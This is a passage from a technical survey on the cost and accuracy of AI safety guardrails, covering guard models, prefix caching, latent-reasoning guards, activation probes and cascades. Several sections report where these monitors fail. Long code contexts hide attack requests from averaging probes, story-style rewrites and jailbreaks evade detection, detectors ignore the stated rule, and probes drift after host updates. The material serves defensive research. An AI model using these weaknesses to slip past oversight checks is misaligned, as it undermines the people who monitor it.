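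Islam and Surdeanu trained separate versions on three datasets and tested each on all three. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version, which has 304 million parameters.

| Guard | AEGIS2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG trained on AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| LEG trained on WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| LEG trained on ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |
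| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.3 | 76.8 | Not given |

Each version did best on the test that matched its training data and scored up to 26 points lower on other tests. LEG's lead over Llama Guard 3 is partly due to this match. A small encoder suits a product with a stable policy and enough labelled examples of its own traffic. If the policy changes often, retraining may cost more than the encoder saves.

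Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B is a compromise between these designs, because it takes a written policy but scores several categories in one pass. For a 1,000-token prompt, that pass takes about 3.4 trillion FLOPs plus the compute needed to process the policy, while four separate calls to ShieldGemma 2B take about 18 trillion.

Combining rules in one pass may reduce accuracy. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that receive a written policy, scored models both on whole policies and on one rule at a time. On its main measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B scored 22.5% with whole policies and 44.5% with single rules. The larger 120B version had the same difficulty, scoring 23.6% and 52.4%. These results don't show how PolicyLM performs, but they give developers a reason to compare its combined scores with separate calls on their own policies before relying on the single pass.

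### Which part of each template a cache can reuse

Prefix caching also saves work, without changing the model. In a guard like Llama Guard, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so two prompts that start with the same 700 tokens have identical keys and values for those tokens. The server stores these keys and values after the first check and starts the next check at the first token that differs. The result is the same, apart from tiny rounding differences.

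The table shows which parts of each template the server can reuse.

| Template | Reusable for every user | Reusable for several policies on one text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | The task and the whole category list | One call already covers all categories |
| ShieldGemma, input check | The sentence on the guard's role | The role and the user's prompt |
| ShieldGemma, output check | The sentence on the guard's role | The role and the user's prompt, but not the reply |
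| Granite Guardian 3.0 | The opening wording on the guard's role | The role and all the messages |
| Shieldstral | The fixed message, setting and question | The fixed message and setting |

Llama Guard benefits most from caching when many users send different texts. With full category descriptions, its prompt for the Linux question is about 810 tokens long. The cache can supply about 740 of them, leaving only the question and the closing instruction to process. For an 8B guard on an H100, this would cut the estimated time from 32 ms to about 5 ms, the time the GPU needs to load the weights. A developer can therefore use the full descriptions with little added delay. The stored policy uses about 100 MB of GPU memory. Input and output checks need separate caches because the template's first sentence specifies whose messages to check.

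Caching also removes most of the repetition in long conversations. In the ten-turn example in the section on cost, Llama Guard had to process 27,500 tokens because the application sent the full history each time. With a cache, it would process each of the conversation's 5,000 tokens once and repeat only the closing instruction of about 60 tokens at each check, for a total of about 5,600. Checking a 500-token reply every 50 tokens would require processing about 1,340 tokens instead of 5,750. But if the application drops the oldest turns to shorten the prompt, the text after the policy changes, and the server can reuse only the policy.

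Caching helps ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian when an application checks one text against several policies. For a 1,000-token prompt and four policies, it reduces the tokens processed from about 4,600 to 1,500 for ShieldGemma, and from 4,500 to 1,400 for Granite Guardian. Granite Guardian keeps this advantage when checking replies, but ShieldGemma has to process the reply again for each policy because the policy comes before the reply in its input.

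This saving conflicts with running the four checks in parallel on separate GPUs, because each GPU would need its own copy of the stored keys and values or have to compute them itself. The setup with the shortest wait may therefore not be the one that uses the least computation.

### A cached 8-bit guard at Uber

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber combined several of these methods. The guard decides whether a message falls within an AI agent's intended job, so it would block a request for medical advice sent to a ride-booking assistant. It uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Uber stores each weight in 8 bits, so the weights take up about 30 GB.

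Uber chose this model after testing several on the same requests:

| Model | Median time | Legitimate requests allowed | General attacks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49% to 67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B, 8-bit | 170 ms | 85% to 93% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8-bit | 95 ms | 99% to 100% | 15% |

The mixture-of-experts model was faster than the dense 8B and blocked far fewer legitimate requests, but it let through about twice as many attacks. Part of its advantage therefore came from answering "allow" more often. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of 8-bit weights, because the team doesn't report results for the same model at full precision.

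In production, the guard outputs one token, "allow" or "block". The instructions and policy come first and make up about 93% of the input, so the server can cache them and process only the rest for each check. As the load on one GPU or similar chip rose from 5 to 50 requests per second, the median time per check rose from 19 to 25 ms. The slowest 10% of checks took at least 57 to 61 ms, depending on the load. The slowest 1% took at least 77 ms at the lightest load and 104 ms at the heaviest. These times exclude delays in the network and the rest of the application.

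The same model took a median of 95 ms in the selection tests. Pal and colleagues attribute a reduction of only about 30% to the new serving system, so the two tests probably differed in other ways, such as how much of each prompt was already cached. The 19 ms figure is best read as the latency possible when most of the prompt is cached and new messages are mostly short.

Because the verdict is one token, it doesn't give the type of violation. The server also rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens before they reach the model, so that they don't delay other users. This limit affects 2.1% of Uber's traffic, but a product that handles long documents would reject far more.

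### Checking a reply token by token

Even with a cache, Llama Guard must reprocess its closing instruction each time it checks a partial reply. Qwen3Guard's streaming variant avoids this with classification heads on its last layer, which return a verdict for each token. The guard keeps a KV cache as the reply grows, so it processes each token only once. With a 300-token input and a 500-token reply, it processes 800 tokens. A conventional guard without a cache would process 27,750 if it checked the reply every ten tokens.

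The saving in GPU time is smaller than the saving in arithmetic. If an 8B guard checks a 500-token reply in a single conversation one token at a time, the GPU must load the weights 500 times, which takes about 2.4 seconds on an H100. A single check of the finished reply takes 32 ms. The 2.4 seconds are spread over the time the host model takes to generate the reply, so the user may not notice them, and a busy server can use each load for many conversations. Sending the guard ten tokens at a time would cut the loading time to about 0.24 seconds, but up to ten tokens might appear before a verdict.

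The guard also has to classify each token before the next one is generated. In a reply that begins "To kill the process", it classifies "kill" before "process" appears. Every token is another chance for a false alarm, so an application might wait for two or more unsafe tokens in a row before it stops the reply, which lets a little more harmful text through. The heads also have fixed categories, so developers can't add a rule by editing the prompt, as they can with Llama Guard.

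### Replacing written reasoning with internal steps

CoLaGuard, the model in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, avoids the delay of written reasoning by using six latent steps. At each step, the model uses a vector derived from its last activation as the next input, without choosing a word. The vector is a mix of that activation (60%) and a weighted average of the embeddings of the most probable next tokens (40%), which keeps it close to the inputs the model learned to process.

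The model was first trained to write its reasoning. Each later training stage replaced one written step with a latent one, until only the labels remained as text. The table compares the 8B models on one H100. F1 is the average over ten tests of prompts and replies.

| Guard | Time per check | Output tokens | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, written reasoning | 4,408 ms | 289 | 83.8% |
| CoLaGuard, latent steps | 342 ms | 13 | 83.8% |
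| Llama Guard 3, no reasoning | 111 ms | 4 | 75.6% |

CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's accuracy in about a thirteenth of the time. Most of its lead over Llama Guard 3 probably comes from the training data, because several of the tests come from datasets that were also used to train it. The finished model still scored 80.9% with all six latent steps removed. The steps therefore account for about three of the eight points in that lead, and perhaps fewer, since a model trained without them might have learned to compensate.

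CoLaGuard must still run its six steps one after another. LR-Guard, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, appends 32 special tokens to the prompt and processes them together in prefill. Eight represent the case that the prompt is safe, eight the case that it is unsafe, and sixteen the comparison. Training makes LR-Guard's activations at these tokens resemble those of its teacher, ARBITER, at the matching parts of ARBITER's written reasoning. On an 8B model, 32 extra input tokens take about 1.3 ms of arithmetic.

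The 133-fold speedup given earlier for a bare verdict, 70 ms against 9.4 seconds for ARBITER, probably overstates the benefit. ARBITER generated at most 88 tokens of reasoning, so it took over 100 ms per token, about twenty times the theoretical minimum for an 8B model. More efficient software would narrow the gap. The 0.66 seconds given for ARBITER in the section on cost was probably an average from batches of 50, because the new timings show the same figure for that batch size. A single check on an idle server would take much longer.

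LR-Guard lost little accuracy compared with ARBITER. Three versions were each tested on three datasets, and LR-Guard's F1 was higher in six of the nine comparisons and at most 1.4 points lower in the other three. Replacing its activations at the latent tokens with those from a text with the opposite label generally lowered the probability of the correct verdict, which is evidence that the verdict depends on those tokens.

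Both guards omit the written explanation that a reviewer could check. LR-Guard can reconstruct one on request, which brings the total time to 2.8 seconds for a single text. But it generates the explanation after the verdict, using a part of the model trained to imitate ARBITER's explanations. The explanation may help a reviewer understand a difficult case, but it isn't a reliable record of why the guard blocked the text.

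## Reading the verdict from the host model's own activations

A probe uses activations the host model has already computed, so it adds only its own arithmetic, whereas even the smallest separate guard has to process the text again.

### How a linear probe scores a text

To train a linear probe, the simplest kind, a developer picks one of the host's layers, runs labelled texts through the host and saves that layer's activations. Training then finds a vector w and a constant b that separate the harmful texts from the harmless ones. The host's own weights don't change. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each number in a token's activation x by the matching number in w, adds up the products, and averages the results over the text's n tokens:

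text score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n + b

risk score = 1 / (1 + exp(−text score))

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and training produced w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = 0. If the activation at "kill" in the Linux question were (2, 1, 1), its score would be 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If the other seven tokens scored −1 each, the text score would be (2 − 7) / 8 = −0.625 and the risk score 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the application would let the question through.

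Reading the verdict from the host's activations works to the extent that the host represents harmfulness as a direction in them. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) says the prevailing view is that language models store high-level concepts as directions, but it points to growing evidence that some concepts have a more complicated structure.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) attached probes to layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, where each token's activation is a vector of 8,192 numbers. At two FLOPs per weight, a linear probe on this host takes about 16,000 FLOPs per token, while an 8B guard takes about 16 billion, a million times as many. The probe's weights fit in 16 kilobytes, compared with 16 GB for the guard, and the probe needs no prompt template.

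### When the activations are free

The comparison holds only if the text passes through the host anyway and the activations are available, as McKenzie and colleagues assume. If a developer wants to screen other text, such as old chat logs or replies from another company's model, the 70B host has to process it first. Processing 1,000 tokens takes 140 trillion FLOPs, nearly nine times as many as an 8B guard uses. Stopping the host after layer 31 would reduce this to about 54 trillion, still more than three times the guard's total.

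A probe also checks the input later than a guard does, because it needs the host model's prefill. With 1,000-token prompts, the guard uses 16 trillion FLOPs on every prompt, while the probe wastes 140 trillion FLOPs of prefill on each prompt it blocks. The guard therefore uses less compute only if more than about 11% of prompts are blocked, which is unlikely outside an attack.

When the host takes earlier turns of a conversation from its KV cache, it doesn't recompute their activations. So to average over the whole conversation, the application has to save the probe's running total from the previous turn.

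### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Averaging over tokens can hide a short harmful request in a long text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on harder material, including attack requests placed among whole code repositories. The matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

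If an attack request has 50 tokens that score +10 each and the surrounding code has 900,000 tokens that score −1 each, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. In the study, the linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 87.9%.

The team's remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. It first passes each activation through a small neural network to get a vector y. Several heads, each with its own learned vector v, then score every token. Each head keeps only its highest score, and the probe adds these up:

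text score = sum over heads of the largest v · y in the text

The attack request now counts the same however much code surrounds it, and MultiMax missed only 0.4% of these attacks. But each extra token gives a harmless word another chance to score highly, and MultiMax flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them. For further experiments, the team chose a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so that one odd token is less likely to cause an alarm.

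| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed when disguised as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

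The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the linear probe's error looks modest even though the probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had lower errors than every probe in the paper's results, although the paper says that one probe outperformed all the prompted language models. The selected probe did beat the smaller Flash Lite, which had an error of 3.71%.

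The selected probe performs nearly as well as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It missed twice as many attacks as Flash when Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten them as stories, but it missed only 2.4% of attacks disguised with published jailbreak methods, compared with 8.7% for Flash.

Training on long prompts is another remedy. An attention probe trained this way had an error of 2.38%, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The study informed Google's use of misuse probes in live Gemini products.

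### What a cascade costs

A probe can be combined with a larger classifier in a cascade. The application passes texts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the larger classifier. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

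The average cost of a check is:

average cost = cost of the probe + share sent on × cost of the larger check

If a linear probe on a 70B host sends 8% of 1,000-token texts to an 8B guard, the average compute per text is 16 million FLOPs plus 0.08 × 16 trillion, or about 1.3 trillion. The guard accounts for almost all of this, so the average is nearly proportional to the share of texts sent on. Average GPU time on an H100 falls from 40 ms to about 3 ms, although each text sent to the guard still takes the full 40 ms. If attackers sent so many borderline prompts that half the traffic went to the guard, the average would rise to 8 trillion FLOPs, so the developer needs spare guard capacity.

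In a cascade, the guard can correct the probe only on texts the cascade sends to it, so it cannot catch a harmful prompt that the probe confidently labels safe.

McKenzie and colleagues instead chose the uncertain cases by ranking texts by probe score and taking those closest to the middle. They sent these to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combination beat either method alone for the same compute, even when the language model had only 1B parameters and was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. But half the texts in each of their test sets were positive cases. In a product where 1% of messages are harmful, the middle of the ranking contains ordinary harmless messages, so this rule would send the wrong ones to the language model, a problem that fixed thresholds avoid.

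Oldfield and colleagues put a cascade inside the probe itself. Their classifier starts with a linear probe on the averaged activation z. If the risk score is close to 0.5, it adds a term for pairs of activation values, then one for triples, and so on:

text score = b + w · z + sum of λ × (u · z)² + sum of λ′ × (u′ · z)³ + …

The pair term can respond to two features that are harmless separately but harmful together. The team tested this on four hosts with up to 30 billion parameters, using WildGuardMix, a dataset published with the WildGuard guard. Accuracy on particular kinds of harm was up to 10% higher than with a linear probe and up to 6% higher than with a small neural network. Stopping early on clear cases preserved nearly all of the benefit, but it saves little computation, because even 64 extra directions u would add only about a million FLOPs per text on a host of width 8,192.

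### Probes against guard models

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compared probes with the usual arrangement, in which a guard checks the prompt before the host starts. The host was Llama 3.2 3B, and each run ended after one output token. The probes combined activations from every layer by pooling (an average or a maximum), by learned weights, or by a larger attention module with 35 million parameters.

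| Setup | Time per prompt | Time added | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | 26.4 ms | | 6.5 GB |
| Host and pooling probe | 29.7 ms | 3.2 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Host and learned-weight probe | 30.9 ms | 4.5 ms | 6.7 GB |
| Host and attention probe | 40.3 ms | 13.8 ms | 7.0 GB |
| WildGuard 7B, then host | 100.3 ms | 73.9 ms | 21.1 GB |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, then host | 123.2 ms | 96.8 ms | 22.8 GB |

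The simplest probe added about a thirtieth as much time as Llama Guard 3, a far smaller advantage than calculated. Fixed delays probably explain the difference, as they did for small guards. The test also overstates the time any check adds relative to the host's own running time, since a real reply would have hundreds of tokens and most products use a host larger than 3B.

On WildGuardMix, the dataset both were trained on, the attention probe had an F1 of 88.6%, almost equal to WildGuard's 88.9%. Meyoyan and Del Corro also ran the probes trained on WildGuardMix on ToxicChat to see how they handled unfamiliar text. The attention probe scored 72.9%, compared with 70.8% for WildGuard and 61.6% for the first Llama Guard. The pooling probe scored only 53.3%. An attention probe trained on ToxicChat reached 84.5%, so training on a different dataset lowered F1 by about 12 points.

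These accuracy tests don't include Llama Guard 3, and the guards were trained on different definitions of harm. The tests are good evidence that a probe on a small host can match a 7B guard trained on the same data, but weaker evidence about guards in general.

McKenzie and colleagues found a larger gap between probes and language models when false alarms had to be rare. Their probes looked for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, which needn't break any policy. On AUC, the probes roughly matched language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. The team concluded that neither was good enough to block users by itself, but that a probe would work well as a first filter.

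### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

Probes and guards may respond to signs of wrongdoing in a text without applying the rule the developer cares about. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues tested this with written regulations in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026). They built their probe without iterative training, using as few as ten labelled pairs, by subtracting the average activation for violating texts from the average for compliant texts. The probe scores new texts along the resulting direction.

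Across 20 areas of regulation and company policy, the probe's AUC was 0.952, compared with 0.908 for Qwen3Guard 8B, 0.875 for WildGuard and 0.749 for Llama Guard 3 1B. The probe had an advantage because the team fitted it on examples from each area, while the guards were trained on general safety. When the team fitted the probe on other datasets, its AUC on this material fell to 0.783. Its average AUC over eleven datasets tested this way was 0.728, the same as that of a classifier that only counts words.

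The team then deleted the rule from each text, and the probe's AUC barely changed, from 0.952 to 0.955, so the probe had been detecting scenarios that sound like violations. To rule out such shortcuts, the team wrote 200 groups of four cases, pairing each of two rules with each of two scenarios. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days. Data kept for 400 days breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, and data kept for 30 days does the reverse. A detector that ignores either the rule or the scenario can only score at chance.

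| Detector | AUC | Groups with all four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, not refitted | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0% to 3.5% |
| Best probe refitted on these cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0% to 0.5% |
| LPG-4B, a guard that receives the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Language model, one-word answer | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

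Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were bound to fail, because the team ran them with their built-in categories and never gave them the rule. LPG-4B's result is more informative. On a related test, it cited the correct clause more than 90% of the time, yet replacing that clause with one that permitted the conduct changed only 7.1% of its verdicts.

This weakens one argument for guards, that a developer can give them a new policy at any time, because a guard's verdicts can depend little on the policy it is given. The audit didn't cover ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian or Shieldstral, and Shieldstral's training on closely related policies may make it less prone to this problem. The result for step-by-step reasoning comes from only 40 of the 200 groups, but its lead is large enough that a cascade with a reasoning model as its second stage looks promising for written rules.

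### Classifiers that score a reply as the host writes it

Probes are well suited to streaming, since the host produces new activations for every token it writes. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG team, describes a classifier that combines activations from several layers, weighting the layers differently at each token. The simplest version scores each token separately. Two others keep a running summary of the conversation, so a token's score can also reflect what came before. The application can request scores at intervals, such as every ten tokens, while the summary still includes every token.

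With Qwen3.5-9B as the host, the version with a recurrent summary had an average F1 of 0.836 on prompts, about the same as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard (0.834). On replies it scored 0.860, compared with 0.866 for the standard version of Qwen3Guard and 0.881 for the best separate guard. It wrongly flagged 13.7% of harmless prompts written to look dangerous, while the streaming Qwen3Guard flagged 7.5%. On harmless prompts from real conversations, it flagged 7.0% and the streaming Qwen3Guard flagged 10.0%.

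On a host with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, PGuard reduced output tokens per second by 0.82% to 2.26%. Running a second large guard raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the host alone. Before optimisation, one version of PGuard slowed its hosts by about 5%, largely because the GPU had to start many small operations and sometimes wait for the CPU. Much of the optimisation went into avoiding these delays, and afterwards the slowdown was 2% or less.

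Of the unsafe replies PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the reply, so an application could stop them early. PGuard can also be the first stage of a cascade, in which a reasoning guard reviews every reply PGuard flags. On replies to jailbreak prompts, adding this review raised the average score from 95.2 to 96.7. All of the gain came from removing false alarms, because the reasoning guard never received the harmful replies PGuard had missed. PGuard flagged only 0.2% of replies to ordinary instructions, so the reasoning guard rarely had to run on them.

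*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar classifier with 15.6 million parameters that chooses four of the host's layers for each token. The main problem was labelling the training data, because public datasets usually label a whole reply as harmful, though its opening words may be innocent. A classifier trained to treat every token of such a reply as harmful learns to raise alarms too early. Training therefore starts with those labels, then uses the classifier's own scores from the previous round to estimate where the harm begins. In one test this reduced false alarms from 137 to 38 but increased missed harmful replies from 10 to 31.

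Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the separate guards on the same data as ADTGuard, which makes the comparison fairer than most. ADTGuard was the most accurate on four of five datasets when any alarm during a reply counted as a verdict. It was the most accurate on one when only the verdict on the finished reply counted, although the differences there were mostly small.

ADTGuard added 2.33 ms per output token to an 8B host generating one reply at a time on an A800 GPU. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, an increase of 12.4%. ADTGuard's arithmetic is at most about 1% of the host's, so most of the added time is again delay from small operations. PGuard's lower percentages come from larger, busier servers and heavily optimised software, so they don't show that its design is faster. A separate 8B guard that checked every token would still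 take longer than ADTGuard, because loading its weights alone would take at least 4.8 ms per token, even on a faster H100.

### Access to the host's internals

A guard needs only text, so it works with any host, including one that a company rents through an API. A probe works only if the developer controls the host's serving software or the provider offers the probe as a service. A company that uses several hosts can use the same guard for all of them but needs a separate probe for each, because the hosts' layers differ in number, width and meaning.

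Even with full access to the weights, reading activations from a busy server is difficult. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes Wrynx's probe software for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM combines tokens from many users' requests in one table, whose rows change at each step. The software has to work out which request each row belongs to, or it could stop the wrong user's reply. In Llama-family models, vLLM also delays part of each layer's calculation, so simply reading a layer's output gives only the result of its last transformation. A probe trained on the full activation would then give meaningless scores without any error message.

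The software relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, so Khatri ties it to a tested version. When a probe triggers a stop, the host generates at least one more token before the stop takes effect. A guard behind an ordinary text interface avoids all of these problems, and a small team may care more about that than about saving the extra pass.

### When the host changes

When the developer replaces the host model, a probe's score for a given text may change because it is computed from the host's activations, while a separate guard's score stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on one version of a model, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to another version. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates.

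In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, the update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUC changed by at most 0.006 in every test, so a developer who checked only AUC would have missed these changes.

AUC may not reflect such a change because an update can move all the scores together without changing their order. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold 1.03 above the new average, so about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed as well.

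Some updates are much riskier than others. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. In the second nine, mainly updates to already instruction-tuned models, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. One of those two increases came from changing Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, an upgrade a real product might make. The two sets of tests also used different data and prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

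The repair takes little compute if the developer knows about the update. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new host and moved the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of them. In the first nine tests, this restored the false positive rate to its target without any new labels. Recalibrating this way with 100-token prompts would take about 35 seconds of GPU time on a 70B host. Sadhu and colleagues found that refitting the probe on ten labelled pairs after fine-tuning a host kept the probe's AUC within 0.007 of its earlier value. The larger danger is that nobody tells the team responsible for the probe about an update.

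### Unfamiliar text and new policies

A probe learns only from its labelled examples, so it may fail without warning on a type of harm they don't include. Sadhu and colleagues found that probes fitted only on safety data were no better than chance at detecting breaches of regulations, and vice versa. Meyoyan and Del Corro accept that a separate guard may still be necessary where threats change quickly. But a few examples from the product can help a great deal. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes noticeably by adding 32 labelled texts like those they would face in use, and with more such texts the probes outperformed a prompted 70B model.

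A linear probe also can't take a written policy as input. A developer can write a rule for Shieldstral or Granite Guardian and test it the same day, but to train a probe they must first collect examples that break the rule and similar ones that don't. Extra rules then take almost no compute to run. A hundred linear probes on a 70B host need about 1.6 million FLOPs per token, a ten-thousandth of what an 8B guard needs, and each probe can have its own threshold.
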